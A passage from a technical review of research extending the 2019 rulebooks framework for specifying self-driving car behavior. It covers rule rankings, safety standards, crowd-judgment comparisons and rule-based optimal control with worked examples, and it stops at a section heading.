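# Research that extended the rulebooks framework for self-driving cars, 2020 to 2026

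## What the 2019 rulebooks paper defined

A self-driving car has to obey traffic law, avoid hurting people, keep its passengers comfortable and reach its destination, and it often can't do all of this at once. In two examples from *Structured AI and Rulebooks*, a web page by the car-parts supplier Aptiv, a car stops at a green light because a pedestrian is jaywalking, and a car crosses a solid lane marking to get around a double-parked truck. A rulebook formally specifies which rule the car should break in such cases. It has a set of rules, each with a score for how badly a car breaks it, and a ranking of which rules matter more. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) proposed the idea in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* for the cars they were developing at the company nuTonomy.

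Emilio Frazzoli, the paper's last author, founded nuTonomy with Karl Iagnemma in 2013. The parts maker Delphi, which soon became Aptiv, completed its purchase of nuTonomy in November 2017 (Delphi, 2017). Aptiv and Hyundai Motor Group formed a joint venture in March 2020, which took the name Motional that August (Motional, 2020). Frazzoli, a professor at ETH Zurich, was Motional's Chief Scientist until March 2021, according to the IEEE Control Systems Society's short biography, *Emilio Frazzoli*.

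Engineers commonly handle competing goals by giving each a weight, adding up the weighted penalties and choosing the plan with the lowest total. Suppose a collision adds 1,000 points and a minute of delay adds one. Then 1,001 minutes of delay count as worse than a collision, and a bigger weight on collisions only raises the number of minutes needed. Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, another of the 2019 authors, objects in Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal* that a weighted sum treats safety as one more factor to trade off. She adds that combining everything into one number makes it difficult to see why the robot acted as it did.

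Designers may instead divide the goals into hard constraints, which a plan must satisfy, and soft ones, which it should satisfy if it can. This fails when no plan satisfies all the hard constraints. For example, a pedestrian may step out too close for the car to stop in time, when the only way around leads into an oncoming car. A planner with a hard "no collisions" constraint then finds no solution, even though the car still has to do something.

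### Rules and violation scores

Censi and colleagues assume that any rule might have to give way to something more important, so they care about how badly a car breaks it. They define a rule as a function that gives each possible outcome a non-negative violation score. Zero means that the outcome complies, and a larger number means a worse violation.

The 2019 rulebooks paper uses a speed limit of 45 km/h as an example. A rule could assign a violation score of 0 for staying below the limit and 1 for exceeding it, but then a car that had to speed briefly couldn't lower its score by slowing down again. Scoring the time spent above the limit fixes this. Multiplying that time by the largest excess over 45 km/h also makes the score depend on how fast the car went. For collisions with people, the paper suggests scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid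 hitting someone will at least slow down as much as possible.

A rule can be any function of this kind, including one learned from data by a machine-learning system. Rules can cover comfort and path length as well as laws.

The paper's word for an outcome is "realization". For a self-driving car, a realization includes the movements of the car itself (the ego vehicle) and all other road users. Later work often uses "trajectory" instead, meaning a vehicle's path and speeds over time. No trajectory counts as infeasible in this scheme, so if every option is catastrophic, the car should take the least catastrophic one. Putting "do not collide" at the top of a rulebook therefore ensures that no lower-ranked rule can justify a worse collision, but it doesn't guarantee that the car never collides.

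### How a ranking of rules becomes a ranking of trajectories

A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a pre-order on them. A pre-order is a ranking in which every rule ranks at least as high as itself, and if rule A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. Two rules can tie, or they can be incomparable, meaning that neither is ranked relative to the other.

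*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives an example of each possible relation between two rules. Avoiding collisions has strict priority over using turn signals correctly. Staying within the drivable area and respecting the lane direction have equal rank, which means someone has decided that they matter equally. The safety of property and the safety of animals are incomparable, so no decision has been made about how they rank against each other.

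The paper uses the ranking of rules to compare trajectories. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule that x breaks more than y does, there is a strictly more important rule that x breaks less than y does. In symbols, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a rule r′ > r with r′(x) < r′(y). If x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x, then x is strictly better. If neither is at least as good as the other, they are incomparable.

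For example, let rule A be "do not collide", B "stay in your lane" and C "keep your distance from parked vehicles". A outranks both B and C, which are incomparable with each other. A car comes up behind a parked truck and has three options, with these violation scores:

| Trajectory | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| x: leave the lane to pass | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| y: squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 |
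| z: hit the truck | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The only rule that x breaks more than z is B. A is more important than B, and x breaks A less than z does, so x is at least as good as z. The reverse is not true, because z breaks A more than x does and no rule ranks above A. So x is strictly better than z. By the same argument, with C in place of B, y is strictly better than z.

Neither x nor y passes the test against the other. Trajectory x breaks B more than y does, and nothing makes up for leaving the lane, because the only rule above B is A, and x and y are equal on A. Likewise, nothing makes up for y's breach of C. The two trajectories are therefore incomparable, and the planner may choose either under this rulebook.

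If B is ranked above C instead, y is at least as good as x, because y still breaks C more but breaks the more important rule B less. Trajectory x is still not at least as good as y, because it breaks B more and there is no rule ranked above B that it breaks less. So y is strictly better, and the car squeezes past in its lane.

When all the rules stand in a single line like this, the comparison is lexicographic: look at the most important rule first, and turn to the next only if there is an exact tie. (One might expect that giving B and C equal rank would also settle the choice between x and y. It doesn't, since the definition asks for a *strictly* more important rule.)

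Censi and colleagues prove that the resulting relation between trajectories is itself a pre-order, which rules out circular preferences, where x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. The hard part is showing that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Suppose x breaks some rule more than z does. The proof uses the two known comparisons to look for a more important rule that x breaks less than z does. Whenever a candidate rule fails, one of the comparisons supplies another candidate that ranks strictly higher. In a finite rulebook this search must end, and it can only end at a rule that x breaks less than z does. Censi and colleagues also prove that two trajectories are equivalent only if they have identical scores on every rule.

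In one experiment, Censi and colleagues showed that a single priority between rules can change which vehicle a self-driving car hits. They tested the planner of a Renault Zoe research car in a scene where two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 m ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving toward it at 1 m/s. The car is traveling at 9.5 m/s and may brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it would need almost 13 m to stop and can't avoid a collision. With one rule for all collisions, scored by the expected speed at impact, the car swerves and hits the vehicle in the opposite lane, because swerving leaves more distance for braking. The researchers then split the rule in two and gave avoiding collisions for which the car is at fault priority over avoiding those that a third party causes. With this change, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle that is driving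 against the traffic.

The car accepts a faster impact to avoid being at fault. Censi and colleagues want national and global regulation, following public debate, to set the priorities that concern safety and liability, instead of leaving such choices to engineers.

### Changing a rulebook without contradicting it

Censi and colleagues define three operations for adding detail to a rulebook and prove what each one preserves. These proofs matter if regulators set some priorities and manufacturers set the rest, because a manufacturer's additions should not overturn the regulator's decisions.

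**Priority refinement** adds a priority between existing rules, as when B moved above C in the example. It must preserve every relation already in the ranking, so a strict priority can't become a tie or reverse. As a result, a strictly better trajectory remains strictly better, and equivalent trajectories remain equivalent. Only pairs that were incomparable can change. The researchers tried this on the Zoe platform with a stationary vehicle to overtake. When lane keeping outranked clearance, the planned path stayed in the lane and passed too close to the vehicle. When clearance outranked lane keeping, the path crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room.

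**Rule aggregation** merges rules of equal rank into one. Incomparable rules can be merged only after someone declares them equal in rank. The formula that combines the scores must be strictly increasing in each score, as a weighted sum with positive weights is. Suppose B and C in the example have equal rank. Merging them as B + C gives x and y one point each and makes them equivalent, while 2B + C gives x two points and y one, which makes y better. The formula can't take the larger of the two scores, because a trajectory that scores 1 on B and 0 on C would then get the same merged score as a worse one that scores 1 on both. Under the two conditions above, aggregation preserves everything that priority refinement preserves.

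So weights do have a place in a rulebook, but only among rules that someone has judged to be equally important. In a third experiment the car had to change lanes near an intersection, with a stationary vehicle in the way. The planner added a penalty for changing lanes too close to the intersection to a weighted penalty for turning, and the best path depended on the weight. (One of the two weights in the comparison was zero. Strictly speaking that falls outside the definition, since it drops the turning rule altogether.)

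**Rule augmentation** adds a new rule below all the existing ones. It preserves strict preferences but not always equivalence, because the new rule can rank one trajectory above another when both have exactly the same scores on every existing rule. It has no effect on any other pair. If the car in the example gets a new lowest rule that favors shorter paths, x and y remain incomparable however much their lengths differ, because a shorter path can't make up for a breach of B or C.

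The main text of the paper groups the three operations together as "strict refinements", and the appendix draws the distinction between them. (The printed definition of a strict refinement seems to have its subscripts swapped, but the theorems make the intended direction clear.)

The condition that a new rule go at the very bottom is demanding. A rule added above an existing rule can reverse a preference. If x was better than y only because of the lower rule, and y does better on the new rule, then y is now better. Even a new rule that is incomparable with the old ones can turn a strict preference into no preference. If someone later declares the new rule equal to an old one and aggregates the two, any result is possible.

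Censi and colleagues imagine an international rulebook, valid everywhere, to which each region adds local rules such as which side of the road to drive on. That fits their theorem if the international rulebook contains only rules that outrank the local ones. If it already includes passenger comfort, the rule about which side to drive on has to be inserted above comfort, and the theorem's guarantee no longer applies. In practice, then, the international rulebook should contain little besides the highest-priority rules. In the Iowa State University article, Konstantin Slutsky, the paper's second author, describes a similar arrangement in which the law sets some base priorities and companies add others that are consistent with them.

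### What the paper left undone

In 2019 nuTonomy's production code used rulebooks with about 15 rules for driving without a human in a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, down to "do not scare farm animals", would take about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups. In their experiments, which used three staged scenes, changing the rulebook changed the planned path in the expected way. These scenes provide little evidence of how a rulebook of 200 rules would behave in traffic. Tech Brew (2026) reports that Motional has moved to a revamped "AI-first" driving system, so the paper is not a guide to the company's current cars.

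The paper also skips over the verification and validation that safety-critical rules need, as noted in a footnote, and does not connect its framework to the car industry's safety processes. Developers at nuTonomy resolved the open priorities until the rules had a total order, and then a planner searched a graph of possible movements for the trajectory that best respected that order. The paper treats the planner as a black box and leaves the efficiency of this process out of scope. The definitions take the set of trajectories as given, with no equations for how a real vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes.

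A more basic gap is that the original rulebooks don't account for uncertainty. Wongpiromsarn points out that they can be used to judge behavior only once it is clear what everyone on the road did. When a car must choose whether to slow down for a pedestrian at the curb, it is still uncertain whether the pedestrian will step out. Each option therefore has a range of possible violation scores, but the 2019 definition compares single numbers.

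## From 2020: rulebooks as a safety specification and a way to score driving tests

Collin, Bilka and colleagues (2021) connected rulebooks to the safety processes that carmakers follow, which Censi and colleagues had not done. In *Safety of the Intended Driving Behavior Using Rulebooks*, they proposed that a rulebook should serve as the written definition of how a self-driving car ought to behave, and that engineers should score the car's driving against it. They first presented the paper at a 2020 workshop, while working for the Hyundai-Aptiv joint venture.

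### Hazards in a car that works as built

Carmakers use ISO 26262, a series of standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), to address malfunctioning electronics. But a car can be dangerous even when nothing is broken. ISO (2022) gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. In another example, a cruise control's specification doesn't fully cover following distance, so the car drives too close to the one in front. Safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, is the absence of unreasonable risk from such shortcomings in the specification or in the performance of the technology.

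Collin and colleagues worked from ISO/PAS 21448, ISO's first guidance on SOTIF. They applied it to cars that drive without human help inside a defined area, although that edition, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2019), was mainly for driver-assistance systems and included a caution that more automated cars might need additional measures. ISO replaced it with ISO 21448 in June 2022. The main changes listed in the foreword to ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022) include an extension to all levels of driving automation and a new clause on what to do once the cars are in use. The next edition reached the working-draft stage in July 2026.

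The SOTIF process starts with a description of what the system is supposed to do. For an airbag, this can be a single instruction to deploy in a moderate to severe crash. For a car in city traffic, engineers would need an instruction for every scenario, and there are far too many. Even if they described a traffic scene by only ten features, each with five possible values, there would be almost ten million scenes, not counting the different ways each might develop over the next few seconds.

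Collin and colleagues also worry that such a list would miss some situations, such as a combination of events in which two instructions conflict or none applies. Traffic law doesn't fill the gaps, because legislators wrote it for human drivers and it gives numbers for only a few things, such as braking distances. A driving system that learns everything from data needs no list, but it has no explicit specification either, so after a collision nobody could trace the car's behavior back to a definition of what it should have done.

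### Three uses for a rulebook

Collin and colleagues use a rulebook first as the functional specification. The same ranking of rules applies in every scenario, so engineers don't have to write separate instructions for each one.

They also require that an outside observer be able to judge every rule, which the 2019 paper did not stress. The violation score depends on what happened on the road, not on what the car's sensors detected or its software predicted. This makes the specification independent of the software, so a developer may use machine learning or any other method as long as the resulting trajectories score well. Engineers can also examine the rulebook before there is any software to test. If the car later misbehaves, they can tell whether the rulebook was wrong or the software failed to follow it.

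In **verification**, the second use, engineers run the car through a known dangerous scenario and compute its violation score for each rule. They can set in advance the largest violation of each rule they will accept, and check that the car's violations were consistent with the ranking.

The third use is **validation**, which concerns dangerous scenarios that nobody has thought of yet. The usual method is to test-drive the cars and count what goes wrong. This takes an enormous amount of driving because fatal crashes are so rare, and a safety driver who takes over in time prevents collisions that the engineers would need to count. Breaches of a clearance rule are much more common. If a car keeps passing too close to other objects, the problem will show up in its scores long before it hits something.

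Engineers can also use the scores to direct testing. They can tag each scenario by the number and rank of the rules the car broke, then concentrate on similar scenarios. If most violations involve clearance, engineers might trace the problem to a component such as the one that locates the car on its map. This works best early on, because changing the software during the final mileage count may invalidate the statistics already collected.

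All this depends on the assumption that rule violations predict crashes. That is reasonable for clearance but weaker for rules such as lane keeping, and Collin and colleagues present no data on either.

### A parked car in a wide lane and a narrow one

Their worked example has three rules, in decreasing order of importance:

1. Keep clear of other objects. The violation score is the fraction of time steps in which the car is closer to something than the minimum clearance.
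2. Stay in the lane. The score is the fraction of time steps spent outside it.
3. Reach the goal in zero time. The score is the number of time steps the car takes to get there.

No car can satisfy the third rule, which is to reach the goal in zero time. Collin and colleagues chose it over "reach the goal in minimum time" because the minimum depends on the scenario. Without a rule of this kind, a car that never moved would not violate any rules.

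A car is parked in the lane, the self-driving car's goal is just beyond it, and the law forbids crossing the line to the left. The self-driving car can follow one of three trajectories. In trajectory a, it stops behind the parked car and stays there. In trajectory b, it drives straight on and passes too close. In trajectory c, it moves to the left and keeps its distance, which it can do without crossing the line only if the lane is wide.

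| Lane | Trajectory | Clearance | Stay in lane | Zero time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | a: stops | 0 | 0 | never arrives |
| Wide | b: passes too close | above 0 | 0 | arrives |
| Wide | c: moves left | 0 | 0 | arrives |
| Narrow | a: stops | 0 | 0 | never arrives |
| Narrow | b: passes too close | above 0 | 0 | arrives |
| Narrow | c: moves left | 0 | above 0 | arrives |

In the wide lane, only trajectory b breaks the clearance rule, so it ranks last. Trajectories a and c tie on clearance and lane keeping, but c ranks higher on the third rule because it arrives, so the final ranking is c, a, b.

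In the narrow lane, b is last again for the same reason. But c now breaks the lane rule and a does not, so a ranks above c regardless of the third rule. The ranking is a, c, b, so the car's best option is to wait behind the parked car forever.

Collin and colleagues call this a logical consequence of the rules. If the developers don't want it, they have to change the ranking or the way a rule computes its score. The suggested remedy is to make the minimum clearance depend on speed. A car that crept past the parked car inside its lane would then break neither of the top two rules, and would beat a by arriving. Under the SOTIF process this counts as modifying the function to reduce a risk, although here the purpose is to get the passengers to their destination without adding one. (It only helps if the lane is wide enough for the smaller clearance. Behind a truck that blocks most of the lane,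 the car would still wait.)

The other option is to change the ranking so that reaching the goal outranks lane keeping. Then c would rank first in the narrow lane, but the car would also cross a solid line anywhere else to save a single time step. This change would also reverse a strict priority, which the 2019 paper's refinements don't allow.

Collin and colleagues suggest that a test might count as passed if the car breaks neither of the top two rules. By that standard, b fails in both lanes, as it should. But because the standard ignores the lower rules, it can pass a useless car. In the narrow lane, c fails too, and the only one of the three trajectories that passes never reaches its destination.

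The example is hypothetical, and Collin and colleagues did not test a vehicle. They assume that the car has perfect information about its surroundings, which excludes perception failures like the misread road sign. They say that the main limitation is the time and resources needed to agree on the rules and their ranking, and that the method alone is not enough to demonstrate safety.

The parked car example also shows that engineers still need scenarios to test a rulebook. They no longer have to write an instruction for each one, but the problem with the three rules becomes apparent only when someone tries them in a narrow lane. Collin and colleagues therefore recommend checking a rulebook against many trajectories in many scenarios before using it.

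### What a rulebook can be traced back to

Collin and colleagues claim that rulebooks make a car's behavior traceable. In *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving*, Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024) note that ISO 21448 requires traceability but does not define how to specify behavior. They criticize the 2019 rulebooks paper, arguing that any ranking depends on assumptions about the context and that a rulebook does not record these assumptions. Developers therefore still need to document them when they design the system.

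One of their examples is a pedestrian who wants to cross the road away from the marked crossing. It may be reasonable to assume that an adult will wait for the car to pass, but a child might walk out, believing they have the right of way. Someone has to decide which assumption to use in the specification. If that decision is recorded only as a number in a formula, a later reviewer can't check whether the assumption still holds.

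These two positions are compatible because they concern different steps in explaining the car's behavior. In the narrow lane, an engineer can trace the car's stop to the priority of lane keeping over progress, and trace the lane rule to the law against crossing the line. This is what Collin and colleagues mean by traceability. The rulebook does not contain the reason for ranking lane keeping above progress, which might be an assumption that parked cars soon drive away. If that assumption is false on some street, the specification is at fault, and the SOTIF process is supposed to find this kind of shortcoming.

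Salem and colleagues propose recording such assumptions in an ontology, a machine-readable description of the things in a traffic scene and the relations between them. They have applied their method to two example scenarios under German law and acknowledge that scaling it up is a challenge. The method also works scenario by scenario, so it requires some of the labor that Collin and colleagues wanted to avoid.

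### Asking people which trajectory is more reasonable

A consistent, well-documented rulebook can still rank trajectories in a way most people would find absurd. In *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021), Helou, Dusi and colleagues, mostly at Motional, compared a rulebook with human judgment. They simulated 576 trajectories across 92 traffic scenarios, showed people videos of two trajectories through the same scenario, and asked which showed more reasonable driving. The 65 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, each reported more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America. Together they gave 40,560 answers about 1,682 pairs. The researchers used these answers to score every trajectory and took the higher-scoring one in each pair as the crowd's choice.

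Subject-matter experts wrote a rulebook of 14 rules without seeing the data. Avoiding collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users came first, then avoiding collisions with vehicles. The rulebook could not decide 118 of the pairs, mostly because one trajectory came too close to a vehicle on the left and the other to a vehicle on the right, and the experts had left those two rules incomparable. (Some of the 118 were pairs in which neither trajectory broke any rule. Under the 2019 definition those are ties.)

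On the pairs it could decide, the rulebook agreed with the crowd 78.9% of the time. Helou and colleagues then used a small decision tree, trained on the data, for the undecided pairs and compared the combination with models that had learned entirely from the data:

| Method | Agreement with the crowd's choice |
|---|---|
| Random forest (hard to interpret) | 82.3% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% |
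| Rulebook plus decision tree | 78.4% |
| Decision tree alone | 76.4% |

The median annotator agreed with the crowd's choice 84.1% of the time, so no method could be expected to come near 100%. Much of the disagreement with the crowd was over pairs that also divided the annotators. The rulebook with its decision tree matched the crowd in 87% of cases where annotators were nearly unanimous, but in only 57%, little better than chance, where they were almost evenly split.

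One pair shows a difference that matters more for safety than these averages. The car hit either a pedestrian or another vehicle, and 29 of 34 annotators preferred the collision with the vehicle. The rulebook also ranked that collision as better, as its top rule required, but the random forest and the logistic regression both ranked hitting the pedestrian as better. A model that is right slightly more often overall can still be wrong in the most serious cases, and designers can rule out such a mistake in advance by ranking the rules.

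The same strictness produced the rulebook's clearest failure. One trajectory went slightly onto the wrong side of the road, and the other passed much too close to a vehicle on the right. All 14 annotators preferred the first. The rulebook rated the second better because driving on the correct side ranked higher, and in a strict ranking even a tiny breach of a higher rule outweighs a huge breach of a lower one. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring a breach of the higher rule when it is below a threshold learned from data. This can fit within the 2019 mathematics, since a rule may give any breach below the threshold a score of zero.

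Other disagreements came from how the experts had written individual rules. The required distance from pedestrians on the sidewalk was apparently too large: none of 14 annotators preferred a car that changed lanes to respect it. For pedestrians on the road, the required distance increased with the car's speed, but not enough. In one pair, 33 of 34 annotators preferred the slower car even though it had the worse violation score. The data also showed that the rulebook lacked rules for comfort and for giving way at crosswalks.

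The dataset covers only two simple maps in sunny weather, with no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and the other road users don't react to the self-driving car. The videos did not always show clearly whether a collision had occurred. The crowd's judgments of what looked reasonable on a screen are some evidence of what the public would accept, but not of what is safe.

### Ranking groups of rules

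Helou and colleagues doubted that experts could rank many more rules by hand. With n rules, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to consider. That is 91 pairs for their 14 rules and 19,900 for the 200 rules that Censi and colleagues thought a full rulebook would need.

In February 2026 another team released a driving benchmark that reduces this work with a hierarchical rulebook. It sorts 19 rules into seven ranked groups, and every rule in a higher group outranks every rule in a lower one. Safety-critical rules come first, followed by rules about keeping to the road and the correct side of it. Next are rules that make traffic safer and smoother, rules that make the car predictable to others, and precautions against foreseeable risks. Progress and passenger comfort come last. Users can reorder the groups, for instance to put progress above the road rules for an ambulance on duty.

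The team tested the top five groups on the Reasonable Crowd data, and their ranking matched the crowd's choice in 80.9% of pairs, or 81.8% after tuning thresholds such as the minimum clearances. Agreement rose to 86% when the team let the ranking vary by scenario, keeping only the safety-critical group fixed at the top. Some of that gain is probably overfitting, because the team chose and scored each ranking on the same answers, with 24 ways to order the other four groups and only about 18 pairs per scenario.

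Still, the result is awkward for Collin and colleagues, who see it as a strength that a rulebook's preferences are the same in every scenario. In one case, several pedestrians walk up close to the car. Under the default ranking, the car should swerve away to restore the clearance, but most annotators wanted it to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the breach. One response is to change the ranking for that scenario. The team also suggests distinguishing breaches that the car causes from those that others cause, much as Censi and colleagues did for collisions. That would keep one ranking for all scenarios but make the rules more complicated.

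The team also found that a small change in a formula can alter the explanation for a rulebook's preference without altering the preference itself. When they changed how the code decides whether a nearby vehicle is in front, to the left or to the right, the preferred trajectory changed in only 23 pairs, but the rule that decided the comparison changed in 251. An engineer who asks why the rulebook preferred one trajectory may therefore get an answer that depends on a detail of the code.

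The benchmark tests driving software on 200 common scenarios and 27 near-accidents based on California collision reports. The team selected the common scenarios to represent several thousand combinations of maneuvers and positions. Each scenario leaves some quantities open, such as speeds and distances. A search program tries different values, scores the resulting trajectory against the rulebook, and uses the score to look for values that make the car do worse.

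The team ran two simple driving agents in a simulator, one that follows a given path and one trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards). Between 77% and 99% of the runs broke at least one rule, depending on the agent and the type of scenario. In its search, the team also found different failures in the same situation. When the car was driving straight through an intersection and an oncoming vehicle turned left across its path, one run ended in a collision, and in another the car swerved off the road to avoid one.

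The percentages come from a search designed to find problems and count a breach of any rule, however minor, so they are not failure rates for ordinary traffic. The priority-weighted scores are more informative. In near-accidents without pedestrians, the path-following agent had an average error of 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 for the trained agent, but the two had almost the same error in common scenarios without pedestrians.

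## From 2021: computing a trajectory from ranked rules

*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) showed how to compute a trajectory from ranked rules. The method takes the rules, along with equations for how a car steers, accelerates and brakes, and produces the controls that the car should apply. Censi and colleagues had treated the planner as a black box, and Collin and colleagues had scored trajectories supplied from elsewhere. Wei Xiao, a doctoral student at Boston University, did the work as an intern at Motional, and Frazzoli and Collin were among the co-authors.

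### A ranking without incomparable rules

When a car can't satisfy every rule, the algorithm needs an order in which to give up rules. Two incomparable rules have no relative priority, so Xiao and colleagues require any two rules to be either tied or ordered, a structure they call a Total ORder over eQuivalence classes (TORQ). Tied rules form a class, and the classes are ranked in a single order.

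In the paper's example, avoiding collisions is the top class, lane keeping and the speed limit share the middle class, and comfort is at the bottom. The better of two trajectories is the one whose most important broken rule is in a lower class. If those rules are in the same class, the trajectory with the smaller maximum score in that class is better. Trajectory a breaks the collision rule, so it ranks below b and c, which break only lower rules. The highest score in the middle class is 0.1 for b and 0.4 for c, so b is best.

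Censi and colleagues did not allow tied rules to be merged by taking the maximum, because the maximum can hide a difference between two trajectories.

All scores run from 0 to 1. For pedestrians, the required clearance is 1 m plus 0.067 m for every m/s of speed. A car that passes one pedestrian at 4 m/s needs about 1.27 m, so if it leaves only 1 m, it is 0.27 m short. Dividing this shortfall by 1.67 m, the clearance required at the car's top speed of 10 m/s, gives a score of 0.16.

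### Turning rules into limits on the controls

A **control barrier function** keeps the car inside a permitted set of states. Let b be the distance to a pedestrian minus the required clearance, so that the car complies when b is zero or more. The controller limits how fast b may shrink, for instance to half of b per second. A car with 10 m to spare may close the gap at up to 5 m/s, a car with 2 m to spare at up to 1 m/s, and a car with nothing to spare not at all. If the car starts in the permitted set and always obeys this limit, it never leaves the set.

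The controls in the vehicle model are jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and steering acceleration. Jerk affects distance only indirectly, by changing acceleration, which changes speed, which changes distance. Xiao and colleagues therefore use high-order barrier functions, which impose the same kind of limit on successive rates of change until the control appears in the formula.

A **control Lyapunov function** pulls the car toward a reference path. It measures the car's error, here its deviation from the middle of the lane and from a desired speed of 4 m/s. The controller must shrink this error at a rate proportional to its size. A slack variable lets the car fall short of that rate, with a penalty for the shortfall, so the car can leave the middle of the lane to get around an obstacle.

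At each moment, all these conditions are linear inequalities in the two controls. Choosing the gentlest controls that satisfy them is a quadratic program, a standard problem that computers solve quickly. The controller applies the result for a short interval, computes the car's new state and solves the next program. Limits on acceleration, braking and steering are physical, so the algorithm never relaxes them.

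Barrier functions need smooth formulas, and the distance between two rectangular cars isn't smooth. The closest points can be two corners, a corner and an edge, or two edges, which makes 64 cases, and the formula changes abruptly between them. Xiao and colleagues cover each rectangle with equal disks centered on its long axis. Two vehicles can't overlap if every disk on one stays clear of every disk on the other, and the distance between two centers is a simple formula. For a rectangle of length L and width W covered by z disks, the radius must be

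r = √((W/2)² + (L/2z)²).

The simulated car is 4 m long and 1.8 m wide. A single disk covering it would have a radius of 2.19 m and stick out 1.29 m on each side, so the car would not enter gaps that it could easily drive through. With three disks, the excess is 0.22 m. Adding disks reduces the excess but adds constraints, so the researchers balance the two when they choose the number of disks in advance. The disks also cover the required clearance around the car, which grows with speed.

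### Relaxing rules from the bottom up

The algorithm first tries to satisfy every rule. If some quadratic program along the way has no solution, it starts again with some classes relaxed, meaning that the car may break their rules at a cost. With three classes, from O1 (least important) to O3 (most important), there are eight sets to try:

| Attempt | Relaxed | Still enforced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | O1, O2, O3 |
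| 2 | O1 | O2, O3 |
| 3 | O2 | O1, O3 |
| 4 | O1, O2 | O3 |
| 5 | O3 | O1, O2 |
| 6 | O1, O3 | O2 |
| 7 | O2, O3 | O1 |
| 8 | O1, O2, O3 | nothing |

The algorithm stops at the first attempt that works from start to finish, then checks the slack of each relaxed rule. If a rule's slack stayed at zero throughout, the car didn't need to break that rule.

The same procedure can test a trajectory from any other planner. A trajectory that breaks no rules passes. Otherwise, the algorithm looks for a better one, relaxing only rule classes that rank no higher than the most important class the original broke. If it finds one, the original fails. Collin and colleagues' method required engineers to decide in advance how large a violation to accept, whereas this test compares the trajectory with what the car could have done in the same situation.

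### Three streets with parked cars

Xiao and colleagues tried this in simulation with eight rules. Minimum speed (3 m/s) was the lowest class, and lane keeping and smooth driving shared the class above it. The other rules ranked higher: clearance from pedestrians, parked vehicles and moving vehicles, the drivable area and the maximum speed. (The printed formula for smooth driving has a subtraction the wrong way round, so gentle driving would count as a breach, but the reported results don't reflect this.)

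Each scenario had a moving vehicle in the next lane and at least one parked vehicle and one pedestrian. The researchers drew a candidate trajectory by hand, adjusted it to what the car could physically do, and tested it.

| Scenario | Trajectory | Violation scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computed | minimum speed 0.539 |
| 1 | Candidate | minimum speed 0.682 |
| 2 | Computed | minimum speed 0.646 |
| 2 | Candidate | pedestrian clearance 0.01, moving-vehicle clearance 0.22, lane keeping 0.23 |
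| 2 | Alternative used in the test | lane keeping 0.124, minimum speed 0.111 |
| 3 | Computed from the ranking | minimum speed only; the car stops |
| 3 | Computed after further relaxation | lane keeping 0.058, minimum speed 0.359 |
| 3 | Candidate | moving-vehicle clearance 0.01, lane keeping 0.025 |
| 3 | Alternative used in the test | lane keeping 0.028, minimum speed 0.742 |

All three candidates failed. In the first scenario, the car couldn't keep its distance from both vehicles at 3 m/s, so the algorithm relaxed the minimum speed and the car slowed down. Its score was 0.539, the same as for driving at a steady 1.4 m/s. Collin and colleagues suggested speed-dependent clearance as a remedy for their parked car.

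The remedy didn't work in the third scenario, where a pedestrian had just got out of the parked car. The best trajectory under the ranking was to stop behind the car, as in Collin and colleagues' narrow lane. The researchers considered this possibly undesirable, so they relaxed lane keeping and smooth driving as well. The solver then computed a trajectory around the car, but it is worse than stopping under their own ranking.

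The third candidate came slightly too close to the moving vehicle, with a score of only 0.01. The alternative avoided this by going so slowly that its minimum-speed score was 0.742, equivalent to a steady 0.8 m/s, and it strayed slightly farther out of the lane. The alternative still counts as better because clearance outranks both speed and lane-keeping, so even a small clearance violation decides the comparison.

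### Limits of the search and the test

With N classes there are 2^N sets to try. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, a July 2021 extension by Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, reports about 400 quadratic programs per attempt, at about 0.04 seconds each. Its scenarios needed two or three attempts, or roughly 30 to 50 seconds. For the dozen priority groups that Censi and colleagues expected in a full rulebook, the worst case is 4,096 attempts, which would require 1.6 million programs and take about 18 hours, not counting any repeated runs to tune the controller.

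The search is slowest in emergencies because the algorithm relaxes the top class of rules only after trying every set of classes that excludes it, which is half of all the sets. With a dozen classes, if the car can't avoid breaking a top rule, the algorithm would make 2,048 failed attempts before relaxing that class.

The method still uses weights within each relaxed set. The objective adds up the squared slacks of all the relaxed rules, with larger weights for more important classes. The weights therefore determine how far the car breaks the rules that the ranking allows it to break. If O1 and O2 are both relaxed, a large enough reduction in O1's slack can outweigh a slight increase in O2's. The slacks measure how far the car misses the barrier conditions rather than the violation scores, so the trajectory that minimizes the objective may not have the lowest scores.

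A pass is weaker evidence than a fail, because a fail comes with a better trajectory that anyone can inspect, while a pass means only that this solver found nothing better. The solver may have missed a better trajectory because the disks rule out a gap that the car would fit through, or because the controller optimizes one short interval at a time and can drive the car into a position from which no solution exists.

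A fail can still be too harsh. The candidate fails if the alternative breaks the same class of rules with a slightly smaller score, even if no passenger or regulator would notice the difference. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this could cause too many failures and suggest adding a "provisional pass" that triggers further investigation.

### Planning with a 20-meter view

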